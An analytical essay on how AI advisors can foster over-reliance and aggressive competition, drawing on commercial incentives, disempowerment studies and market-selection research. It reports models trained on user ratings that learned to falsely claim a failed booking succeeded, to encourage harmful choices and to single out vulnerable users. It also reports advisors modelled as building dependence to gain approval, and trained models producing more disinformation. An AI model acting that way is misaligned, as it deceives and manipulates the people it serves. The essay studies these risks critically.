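An unintended error in an AI advisor's estimate of its own competence can also persist because it benefits the developer. A developer may know that its model puts its success rate at 90 per cent when the true rate is 80, and leave the error alone because the higher figure leads customers to delegate more work to the model. Tests of the model alone would not reveal this motive. Better evidence would be developer records showing that it corrected underconfidence promptly but left equally large overconfidence in place.

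## Commercial and training incentives to deepen reliance

A supplier's pricing affects whether it profits when a customer delegates more to AI. Suppose the parts company pays £30 a month for each of the 20 managers who use its AI advisor. If the board hands the sales division to AI and 12 of those managers leave, the supplier's income falls from £600 a month to £240. Under per-user pricing, the supplier loses income when a customer follows advice to replace managers, unless the supplier also sells the system that replaces them.

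A supplier that sells subscriptions earns mainly from renewals, so it gains from advice that makes its product hard to give up, such as advising managers to keep every customer record in the product and stop maintaining their own spreadsheets. It does not gain from heavy use, because a manager who asks hundreds of questions a day might cost £45 a month to serve and still pay £30. The most profitable customer would therefore be one who feels unable to cancel but asks few questions.

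Usage charges give the supplier a reason to encourage heavier use. At a penny for each price it reviews, a system that reviews 10,000 prices a day would bring the supplier about £3,000 a month. The supplier then earns more if the advisor recommends reviewing prices hourly, or removing a manager whose approval slows the system down. It also gains from harder competition, since a rival that responds with its own hourly reviews will buy more processing too, perhaps from the same supplier. Heavy users now cover the cost of serving them, so that cost no longer discourages the supplier from promoting heavy use. The main limit is the customer's bill, which a finance director can compare with the extra profit from hourly pricing.

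If a supplier charges more for an agent that acts than for a chat model that advises, it gains directly from advice to delegate. Liability for the agent's mistakes can turn that gain into a loss. For example, an agent might earn its supplier £2,000 a month in profit and make one pricing mistake a year that costs £40,000. The supplier loses £16,000 a year if its contract makes it pay for the mistake, but makes £24,000 if the customer pays. Customers may also be reluctant to delegate. When Park and colleagues asked people which of three AI advisors they would use for new tasks, people chose none of them 12 per cent of the time if the advisor would only be consulted, and 38 per cent if it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical and private, so companies may be less reluctant.

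Advertisers pay for human attention, so an assistant that carries advertising earns more from a chairperson who talks through every decision with it than from an automated sales system whose output nobody reads. Its supplier would gain from advice that prolongs the conversation or leads to an advertiser's product. Such advice would favour delegation only when the advertiser sells something like sales software. Each extra answer also costs money to produce, so long conversations are profitable only if they bring in more advertising revenue than they cost. Users who discover that an advertiser influenced one answer may stop trusting the rest, but this protects them only if they can detect the influence.

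Professional buyers can resist more easily because they can test an advisor before buying it and threaten to leave. But Park, who used business dilemmas to show how training can lock in a model's recommendations, argues that a company can rewrite the advisor's instructions and decide how staff use it but can't undo the supplier's training. If that training made an advisor recommend more AI too readily, better prompts might not correct this, and the company would then have to change supplier.

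These incentives show what a supplier could gain, not that any supplier has trained an advisor to give such advice.

### How training can foster reliance without commercial intent

A developer that only wants its advisor to be useful can still unintentionally train it to foster reliance. Suppose a company's chair asks why sales of tractor filters have dropped. The advisor could teach her to find the cause in the company's records, or it could tell her the cause and offer to look again next week. If 30 per cent of users return the next day after the first kind of answer and 40 per cent after the second, training that rewards return visits will reinforce the second. The same reward would also reinforce answers that bring people back because they are good, so the developer may take the higher return rate as evidence of a good product and not investigate further.

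User ratings can have a similar effect. They cost a supplier nothing to collect, and satisfied users tend to use a product more. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what a model might learn from such ratings. The researchers started with a small Llama model that its maker had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the conversations users liked and away from those they disliked, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

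Researchers used four settings in which a harmful answer could earn a better rating. In one, the model tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed and the user couldn't see this. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. In another setting, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, praised the model for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training.

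The booking result matters most for delegation. A board that has handed over its sales division sees what the system reports more often than what it does. If the system's training rewards the board's satisfaction, reports that leave out failures may score better than honest ones.

Williams and colleagues also found that a model could learn to treat users differently. They divided the users who discussed personal problems into those who rewarded harmful encouragement and those who did not. Even when the first group made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. A tester who sampled a few dozen conversations could easily miss this. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved scores on safety tests but did little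 to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These experiments show what this kind of training can do, but they don't measure how often it happens. The researchers chose four settings where harmful behaviour was rewarded, and they call one of them unrealistic. They also asked for descriptions of the vulnerable users that hinted they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. This made those users easy to recognise, whereas real users may give weaker clues.

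Part of this set-up has since appeared in a real product. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that included, among several changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. There is also now evidence from another company's users about which conversations people rate highly.

### Disempowerment in real conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study that described people asking an AI's permission for lifestyle choices, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer website from 12 to 19 December 2025. It considers people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

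By this definition, deferring to someone or losing a skill is not disempowering in itself. People who use satellite navigation and forget how to steer by the stars have not lost any power. It would be more serious if the parts company's board could no longer tell whether its prices served the company's aims.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. The last row of the table covers dependence on the AI to cope with daily life, which the researchers treat as a risk factor. The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

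| What the conversation showed | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

The third row is the closest to delegation because it covers people who hand value-laden decisions or actions to the AI. A moderate case might be someone who regularly asks the AI what to do about significant matters, and a severe case someone who hands over many decisions in several areas of life. Moderate cases were more common in this row than in any other, and severe cases were rarer.

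The severe rates are uncertain. On test conversations, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. If the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases of belief distortion as severe, those mistakes would account for more than half of the severe cases in the first row.

The potential for disempowerment also varied by topic. It was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with about 1.2 per cent of those about business and finance. This is mildly reassuring for the parts company, although the study covered consumer accounts. Because it looked at each conversation separately, it also could not have detected a chair who asked the AI to make one more decision each week until she made none herself.

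The people in these conversations usually asked for the verdicts, scripts and instructions they got, and rarely objected to them. Anthropic concludes that people were giving up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. Reducing sycophancy would therefore help but not be enough to prevent this, since a model can write someone's difficult messages every day without flattering them or agreeing with anything false.

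The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, often because they expressed regret. But it stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, probably because they had not realised the beliefs were false.

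Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations over that year. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of conversation that people chose to rate had changed.

A reward based directly on such ratings could therefore reinforce disempowering answers. The evidence is indirect, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who want an AI to decide for them may give higher ratings anyway. The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 invented prompts that invited a disempowering reply, they generated 32 answers and used the model to pick the best. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. A developer can apparently avoid training an AI to match its users' preference for such answers, but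 ordinary preference training doesn't remove them either.

### Whether assistants leave decisions to their users

Developers differ widely in how far their models leave decisions to users. *HumanAgencyBench* tested 25 models, the newest from 2025, on six behaviours that support people's control over their own lives. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users and another scored the replies, deducting points for specified faults. On leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8.

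A low score isn't always a fault in an advisor. The typical reply expressed hesitation but ended by recommending a course of action, which is what a board usually wants. Such a recommendation is riskier for the users in this test, who had promised to follow the answer they got after a single message.

Anthropic's models supported users' control most overall but scored lowest, at 25.1 per cent, on respecting unusual values. In that test, a model lost marks if, for example, it steered a user who cared greatly about palindromes towards more conventional benefits such as money. Scores also varied greatly between models from the same company. When users asked a model to take on a role such as partner or financial adviser, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 per cent for maintaining boundaries, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7 per cent.

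The results are hard to explain by business model alone, because OpenAI's own models ranged from 2.1 to 48.8 per cent on leaving decisions to the user. Training choices probably matter more, at least for replies to a single message. The benchmark did not test whether a model increases users' reliance over months.

### How an advisor that only talks can gain influence

Oberman (2026) models that longer process mathematically in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. By then the assistant largely determines where the car goes, though it has only ever given advice.

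In the model, a person follows the advice in a share ε of rounds and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message can change that share:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. In each round the advisor gives either the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful answer that builds some. The less useful answer earns c less approval in that round. But people who defer to an advisor question it less and rate it higher, so approval in later rounds rises by α for each unit of reliance. The advisor aims for the highest total approval, giving each round γ times the weight of the one before.

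Oberman considers a case where c is 0.1, η is 0.01, α is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.95 and reliance never fades. Starting from no reliance, the first reliance-building message loses the advisor 0.1 immediately and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains total 0.097 after discounting, which is too little to make up for the loss. In a session of 16 rounds they total 0.102, so the advisor gains by sending the message. If the relationship has no end, Oberman's formulas imply that the advisor will build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows about 47 per cent of its advice. If γ were 0.99, it would continue until the person followed about 90 per cent.

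Oberman measures a person's power by how much value they can guarantee themselves whatever the advisor says. In his example, a person left alone would do a valuable task every round, but the advisor can direct them to a worthless one. If they follow 47 per cent of the advice, they can guarantee only 53 per cent of the original value. If a kind advisor always recommended the valuable task, they would lose nothing in practice but would still depend on the advisor's goodwill.

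A safety check at launch does not limit this loss, because reliance grows afterwards through messages that each look harmless. The parts company could limit it with a cap on reliance that the advisor can't alter, such as requiring managers to set half of all prices without seeing the advice. But Oberman's general guarantee is weak. At a γ of 0.95, it rules out total loss only if the cap is below 5 per cent. Regular resets remove the advisor's reason to send a reliance-building message if they return reliance to zero before the advisor has gained back what it gave up by sending the message. Oberman gives wiping the advisor's memory as an example, but this may not change a person's habit of relying on it.

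Neither a cap nor a reset reverses what the advisor has already steered the person into doing. They also don't restore lost skills, which the model doesn't include. These may be the most serious losses for a board that has already dismissed its managers.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that approval rises with reliance. If it doesn't (α = 0), the advisor has no incentive to build reliance. The ratings of Claude conversations fit this assumption but don't establish it, because they don't show that the same answer earns a better rating from a more reliant user.

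Building reliance is worthwhile for an advisor only if the reliance also lasts. If it faded by 10 per cent a round in Oberman's example, the extra 0.01 would be worth less than 0.1 in total, even if the relationship never ended, and building reliance would never be worthwhile. The advisor must also care about later rounds. Williams and colleagues note that current training methods maximise only short-term outcomes, which would give an advisor little reason to work towards next year's approval. A developer that rewarded return visits over many months would come closer to Oberman's assumption.

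The model also leaves out much of what makes advice useful. A person in it either follows the advice or ignores it, and can't use it to form a better plan. This excludes, for example, a chair who rejects a memo's recommendation but uses two of its arguments. Reliance in the model doesn't depend on whether the advice is good, so a driver who trusts accurate directions is represented in the same way as one who has stopped checking them.

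### When reliance outlasts the reason for it

Reliance is warranted when checking would cost more than it saves. Suppose it costs the parts company £20 of a manager's time to check a recommended price, and an undetected mistake costs £500. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, checking prevents an average of £10 in losses, so the manager is right to skip it. If the error rate rises to 8 per cent after a change in the market or an update to the advisor, checking would prevent an average of £40 in losses. A manager who still doesn't check leaves the company £20 worse off per recommendation, on average, than if they had checked.

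A company might keep relying on an AI advisor after its advice gets worse because nobody notices the decline, or because nobody there can still do the work. It might also notice but stay because moving its records would cost too much. Oberman compares his advisor to a kind of firm economists have studied, which charges low prices to win customers and raises them once customers find it hard to leave. A supplier could similarly provide an excellent advisor at first and spend less on it once customers depend on it. High renewal rates would not reveal this, because satisfied customers and stuck customers both renew.

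None of the studies above measured whether people keep relying on an advisor after its quality falls. The parts company could test this by planting a known mistake in one of every hundred recommendations, recording how many the managers catch, and correcting the rest before they reach customers. If the advisor's real error rate rises and the managers catch no more of the planted mistakes than before, their reliance no longer depends on how good the advice is.

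## How markets could select advisors that urge aggressive competition

The incentives to deepen reliance act on each supplier separately. Competition between suppliers could also make advice more aggressive, even if no supplier wanted that. Aggressive advice here means advice to race, such as skipping a trial, selling at a loss to hurt a rival, or staking the company on a single move. The argument has four premises:

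1. AI advisors differ in how aggressive their advice is.
2. Clients choose between advisors by the results they can see, or by how appealing the advice sounds.
3. Aggressive advice does better on that measure.
4. Suppliers copy the advisors that sell.

If all four conditions hold, boards will drop the advisors that urge restraint, and suppliers will model their next products on the ones that remain. The advice that spreads may not be good, because visible results can be misleading.

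### How copying winners can spread worse advice

Suppose 1,000 firms follow a cautious advisor and each earns 1. Another 1,000 follow a bold advisor whose plans earn 2.5 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, an average of 0.75. About 300 of the bold firms will still earn 2.5, more than any cautious firm. A newcomer who studies the 300 or so best performers will find that they all used the bold advisor. If she copies them, she will earn 0.25 less on average than if she had followed the cautious advice.

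Looking at more firms makes this mistake more likely. A newcomer who picks two of the 2,000 firms at random and copies the more successful one ends up with the bold advisor 40 per cent of the time. This rises to 56 per cent if she copies the best of five and 96 per cent if she copies the best of 20, because a larger sample is more likely to include a lucky bold firm. She would choose correctly if she compared the average results of each advisor's clients, but she would need to find the clients that failed. Some will have closed, and suppliers have little reason to publicise them.

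Longer records help less than one might expect. If luck is independent each year, a cautious firm earns 10 over ten years and a bold one earns 7.5 on average. But about 150 of the bold firms will succeed in at least five years and earn 12.5 or more, so the best 150 records still all belong to the bold advisor's clients.

### When bold advice is right for the client

Boldness can be rational if only first place earns a reward. Suppose ten firms compete for an exclusive contract worth far more than a year's earnings, which goes to the firm with the highest earnings, with ties broken at random. If all ten are cautious, each has a 10 per cent chance. A firm that switches to the bold plan while the others stay cautious wins 30 per cent of the time. If the other nine are already bold, a cautious firm wins only when all nine fail, which happens 4 per cent of the time, and switching raises its chance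 to 10 per cent.

Each firm therefore does better by being bold, whatever the others do. Once all ten have switched, each has the same 10 per cent chance as at the start, but together they earn an average of 7.5 instead of 10. An advisor that recommended the bold plan would match the disinterested baseline. Better information about past results wouldn't change the clients' choice, because they have made no mistake.

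Clients can also knowingly choose bold advice when others bear their losses. Suppose a bold plan earns 4 with probability 0.3 and otherwise loses 1, and the client's lenders bear the loss. The client expects 1.2 from the bold plan and 1 from the cautious one. But the lenders' expected loss of 0.7 reduces the bold plan's total value to 0.5. The parts company would be in this position if it let its sales system grant credit with few checks and then couldn't pay its suppliers when customers defaulted.

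### Whether advisors differ enough

Models differ greatly in how willing they are to cooperate, but less in other traits that matter for racing. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games from economics. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time. However, all 25 models scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness, and 20 scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. The bold advisor in the example differs from the cautious one in the risks it recommends. These results suggest that most models take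 few risks when they play for themselves, though they might advise others differently.

Selection also requires traits to last, because clients who choose an advisor for last year's results get more of the same only if this year's version behaves similarly. A market can't steadily select for a trait that the next round of training may reverse. Affonso found large changes between generations. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

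Advice on business strategy seems to vary less. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports on a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona that ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers asked each model to choose between two responses to a business problem, such as pursuing long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to automate jobs or to help the people who do them. The models usually clustered on the same option, and rewording the question often made little difference. They tended to favour long-term strategy and helping workers over replacing them. If real clients get similar advice, markets would have little variety to select from, and the advice would initially lean against delegation to AI.

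Competition may keep products alike. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which competing generative models tend to produce similar content, although stronger competition can counteract this. However, a firm that resells a model under its own brand can make it more aggressive with a paragraph of standing instructions, so today's lack of variety is weak protection against aggressive advisors.

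### What clients respond to

People who buy advice tend to prefer confident advisors. In the experiments reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, overconfidence helped people sell their advice, and competition with other advisors made them more overconfident, even when the advisors differed in quality. *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a post on the blog Crossing Wall Street that appears to describe the same experiments, adds that buyers in later rounds tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but that their preference for confidence outweighed this.

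A confident advisor won't always urge aggression, since it can be quite certain that the parts company should wait. But an advisor that recommends a year's trial admits that the outcome is uncertain, so caution may be harder to sell. Leaders may also be more receptive to advisors who favour confrontation. However, users in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment showed no preference for a more sycophantic chatbot, so clients don't simply want as much encouragement as possible.

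Some companies may ask an AI system which advisor to buy, and AI buyers seem to resist overt sales pressure. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested whether persuasive wording could get three models to recommend an invented brand over an established one with identical specifications. Wording that resembled evidence, such as references to clinical trials or user testimonials, worked in 50 to 73 per cent of cases. Sales pressure, such as a warning that stocks were low, worked in only 10 to 13 per cent. With one model, a moderate claim of authority worked 55 per cent of the time and an aggressive one 9 per cent. The experiment concerned sales copy, not strategic advice, but it suggests that an advisor that urges aggressive competition would sell better to AI buyers if it were marketed with a convincing case study rather than sales pressure.

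### Whether aggressive strategies win

The third premise fails in some simulations where players meet repeatedly. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied a test from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) to four newer models. Each model wrote strategies for the prisoner's dilemma with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes, then turned them into code. The strategies played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. In a simulated population of 12 agents, those that scored higher were more likely to replace others with copies of themselves, until all 12 shared one attitude.

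In every case, aggressive strategies took over less often than they would have by chance. If four of the 12 agents start out aggressive and earnings make no difference, aggression will take over in a third of runs. It did so in 2 to 27 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt. If eight start out aggressive, the chance rate is 67 per cent, and the actual range was 12 to 65 per cent.

Aggressive strategies did better when the researcher simulated mistakes by giving each move a 10 per cent chance of flipping. With eight aggressive agents at the start, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies then took over in up to 77 per cent of runs. Chance alone would give 67 per cent, and nine of the 12 combinations of model and prompt still fell below that. The models could also improve such strategies. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies at first earned 61 per cent as much as its cooperative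 ones, and 91 per cent as much after the model had criticised and rewritten them.

Aggression probably did badly because opponents had hundreds of rounds to retaliate. Two companies that sell parts and will compete on price for years are in a similar position, and an advisor that urged a price war might soon lose its client money. When companies compete for a single contract, the loser has no later round in which to retaliate.

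*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found the opposite in a simulation closer to the selection argument. The simulation assumes that users see how much other people's AI agents earn and copy the most successful set-ups. The agents came from three models and played three games in which the group does best if everyone contributes or shows restraint. In groups of 64, selfish agents came to dominate and welfare collapsed in all three games. Groups of four stayed noticeably more cooperative in two of the games.

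Group size matters because a member of a large group who pays nothing into a common fund still gets nearly all the benefit. The selfish set-up therefore earns the most and others copy it, which leaves the fund poorer, so the losses again fall on others. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching, and anything users want besides earnings. These would probably slow the copying. Zúñiga Bolívar notes the conflict with his own results and leaves open whether the selection method or the population size explains it.

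### Training a model on what sells

Suppliers can copy successful products deliberately, but training can also do so automatically. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model learns from messages that win over an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two versions for each item, and GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people with different life stories, each choosing between the two. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

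GPT-4o checked messages about new items for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harms. The table shows some results for text feedback. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50 per cent of its contests against the untrained version.

| Model and task | Contests won after training | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
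| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm usually rose, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The clearest case is Qwen on the social media task, where disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29 per cent even though its posts became more popular, so gaining popularity doesn't always require more disinformation.

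Low starting rates make some of the increases look larger than they are. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 per cent, but this was a rise from about 9 to 15 misleading pitches in 1,024, which could easily be due to chance. Qwen also gained almost no sales from that training, so the result provides little evidence about a trade-off between sales and honesty. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

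The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18 per cent on average, as did populist language in campaigns, by 19 per cent. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by 6 per cent.

In one test, real people shown pairs of product descriptions preferred those from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent), close to the result with simulated buyers. This supports the claim that such training makes sales copy more appealing. The test didn't measure how people would react after finding that a product lacked a promised feature, and the researchers acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication.

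The study concerns persuasion of customers, voters and readers, not advice to the client who pays for the model. A client has more reason than a passing reader to check the model's claims, and may use the model long enough to see the consequences of its advice. Researchers could test the selection argument directly by having simulated boards choose between pairs of strategy memos, training an advisor on the winning memos, and measuring whether it becomes more likely to recommend dropping safeguards.

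### When competition disciplines advisors

Competition could also improve advice. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that a user can do about as well with several misaligned providers as with a perfectly aligned one, provided that some weighted mix of the providers' aims comes close to her own:

user's value ≈ w₁ × provider 1's value + w₂ × provider 2's value + … + a constant

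In one version of the model, each provider commits to a fixed AI system, and the user evaluates them all and picks the best. Her aims are roughly a weighted mix of the providers' aims, with no negative weights. Suppose every system on offer serves her badly. An outcome that is much better for her must also be better for at least one provider. That provider can offer a system that produces this outcome, and she will choose it. The market therefore settles only when she is doing nearly as well as she could.

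In the paper's example, a doctor consults AI systems from competing drug companies. Each system favours its owner's drug, but if every relevant company takes part, the biases cancel out in the average. Averaging may not remove a bias that the advisors share, such as one towards delegating to AI. Suppose the parts company can buy sales system A, buy sales system B or keep its managers, and its two advisors come from the suppliers of A and B. Each supplier cares about the company's profit but also gains b if the company buys its system. Averaging the two suppliers' aims equally adds b/2 to the value of buying either system and nothing to the value of keeping the managers. Competition can stop the advisors favouring A over B, but it gives neither a reason to argue for the managers.

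A third advisor whose supplier gains b when the managers stay would restore the balance, because an equal mix of the three would add b/3 to every option. A supplier that charges for each human user might have this interest. Competition therefore restores the balance only if suppliers have opposing interests, and adding more suppliers with the same interest doesn't help.

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find that in markets with many users, a similar guarantee holds for every user if providers can also tailor their systems to each one. If each provider must offer everyone the same system, the market can settle on systems that reveal almost nothing useful, because a provider may withhold information from everyone to stop some users acting on it. The result assumes that users choose their provider, questions and actions optimally.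 Real users may not, and in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, giving models a profile of the user made them agree more often when they should not have. Personalisation could therefore help clients who judge advice by its results but harm those who judge it by how agreeable it is.

Quick, clear feedback makes good judgment easier. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who sent factual questions to competing AI systems and learned at once whether each answer was right. Qwen3, the most accurate system, joined one market halfway through and won 36 per cent of the remaining questions, more than any rival. But market share didn't closely follow accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 were almost equally accurate, yet before Qwen3 arrived, DeepSeek received 21 per cent of the questions and Llama 14 per cent.

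Strategic advice gives much slower feedback, and luck affects the results more. In the example of the 2,000 firms, suppose a newcomer knew that cautious advice always earned 1. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting that bold advice was worse, it would need the results of about 165 randomly chosen bold firms, including the failures. No published study seems to have tracked which AI advisors companies keep and how those companies' strategies turned out. A board decides only once whether to hand over its sales division, so it has to learn from other companies' results, and it will mostly see the results that suppliers choose to publish.

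## Why hawkish human advisers tend to prevail

Aggressive advice may win even before anyone sees its results, because listeners find it more convincing than they should. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) makes this argument about national leaders. It expands a short 2007 article in *Foreign Policy* by Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied decision-making, and Jonathan Renshon, who studied national security decisions.

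By "hawkish" they mean inclined to suspicion, threats and force in a conflict, and against concessions. A dove leans the other way. They argue that when a leader hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove, common biases in human judgment make the hawk's case more persuasive than it deserves to be. They claim that these biases make leaders choose conflict more often, not that hawks always win or are always wrong.

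### How the biases work in a conflict

Most people overrate their own abilities and their control over events, which can make two sides fight when both would gain from a deal. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Each would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 40 to each on average, so two countries that judge their chances correctly could agree on any split between 40–60 and 60–40. If each believes it has a 65 per cent chance, each demands at least 55 and no split satisfies both. They go to war and get an average of 40 each, although an equal split would have given each of them 50.

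Kahneman and Renshon cite a 2006 experiment by Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues that looked for a link between overconfidence and aggression in a wargame. Players first ranked themselves against the other players. Then, in each of six rounds, they led an imaginary country and chose to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. They expected a bonus for winning, and more than one strategy could win. Players were generally too optimistic, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, though this link was statistically significant only for men. The experiment measured confidence but didn't vary it, so it doesn't show that overconfidence caused the attacks, and aggressive people may simply also rate themselves highly.

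People also tend to explain others' actions by their character and neglect their situation, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In a classic experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and judged what the writers really thought. Their judgments hardly changed when they knew the writer had been told which side to take. In a conflict, the error works in the hawk's favour whatever the rival does, because people see a threat as showing the rival's true nature and assume that a rival who backs down had no choice. This pattern appeared in interviews with political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. Thinking harder doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, players who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives and strategies became more suspicious of them.

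Besides misreading their rivals, leaders assume that rivals understand their intentions. During the Korean War, American-led forces advanced towards the Yalu River, on China's border, without intending to invade China. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the Chinese could have had no evidence at all that these forces meant them harm. But China had already warned that it would intervene if foreign troops crossed into North Korea, and it sent almost 800,000 soldiers. A leader who thinks her peaceful intentions are obvious sees little point in a dove's proposal to reassure a rival.

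Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, makes concessions harder. In one experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug valued it at $7.12 on average, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.50. If two countries each feel the loss of one of their own missiles twice as strongly as the removal of one of the other's, each will want the other to give up at least two missiles for every one it gives up itself, and no treaty can satisfy both. The effect is weaker for things people hold to trade, and experienced traders show little of it.

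Leaders who are already losing may take worse risks. Most people would rather accept a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for certain, although the average loss is the same. Surrender is a certain loss, so a leader may fight on for a slim chance of avoiding it, even when the likely result is a bigger defeat. After territory changes hands, both sides can think this way, because the winner quickly comes to regard the land as its own while the loser still counts it as a loss.

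A hawk can also make a benefit sound certain when it depends on a war that may never happen. Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and Israeli hawks later opposed returning it because it would be valuable in another war. Suppose, with invented figures, that Israel had a 20 per cent chance of losing such a war with the Sinai and a 30 per cent chance without it, but that returning it would cut the chance of war from 50 to 20 per cent. Israel's overall chance of fighting and losing would then be 10 per cent if it kept the land and 6 per cent if it returned it. The hawk's argument leaves out the lower chance of war. Kahneman and Renshon think the decades of peace after Israel returned the Sinai strongly suggest the hawks were wrong, although one good outcome can't establish what the odds were.

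Finally, people discount a proposal because a rival made it. Some discounting is sensible, since a rival may know about a catch. But in one study, Israeli Jews rated the same peace plan, written by Israel's own government, lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians.

### How well the thesis holds up

Kahneman and Renshon admit most of their evidence comes from experiments that had nothing to do with conflict. Nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision, so the two researchers compare leaders' judgments with those of an imagined objective observer. Historians who take the observer's place already know how events turned out, which makes past leaders look more foolish than they were. Hawks are also sometimes right. In the 1930s, many politicians excused Hitler's actions as a reaction to Germany's position after the Treaty of Versailles, when his character was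 the better explanation. Kahneman and Renshon say they noticed the pattern by chance while listing biases, found no deep reason for it, and can call it at most "intriguing".

Counting biases doesn't measure their combined effect, and some of them can favour doves. Most people refuse a bet with equal chances of losing $100 and winning $200. Similarly, a leader at peace might refuse a war she has an even chance of winning, even if she would gain twice as much from victory as she would lose from defeat. Loss aversion favours hawks mainly when keeping the peace means giving something up. Overconfidence can also make a leader too hopeful about negotiations.

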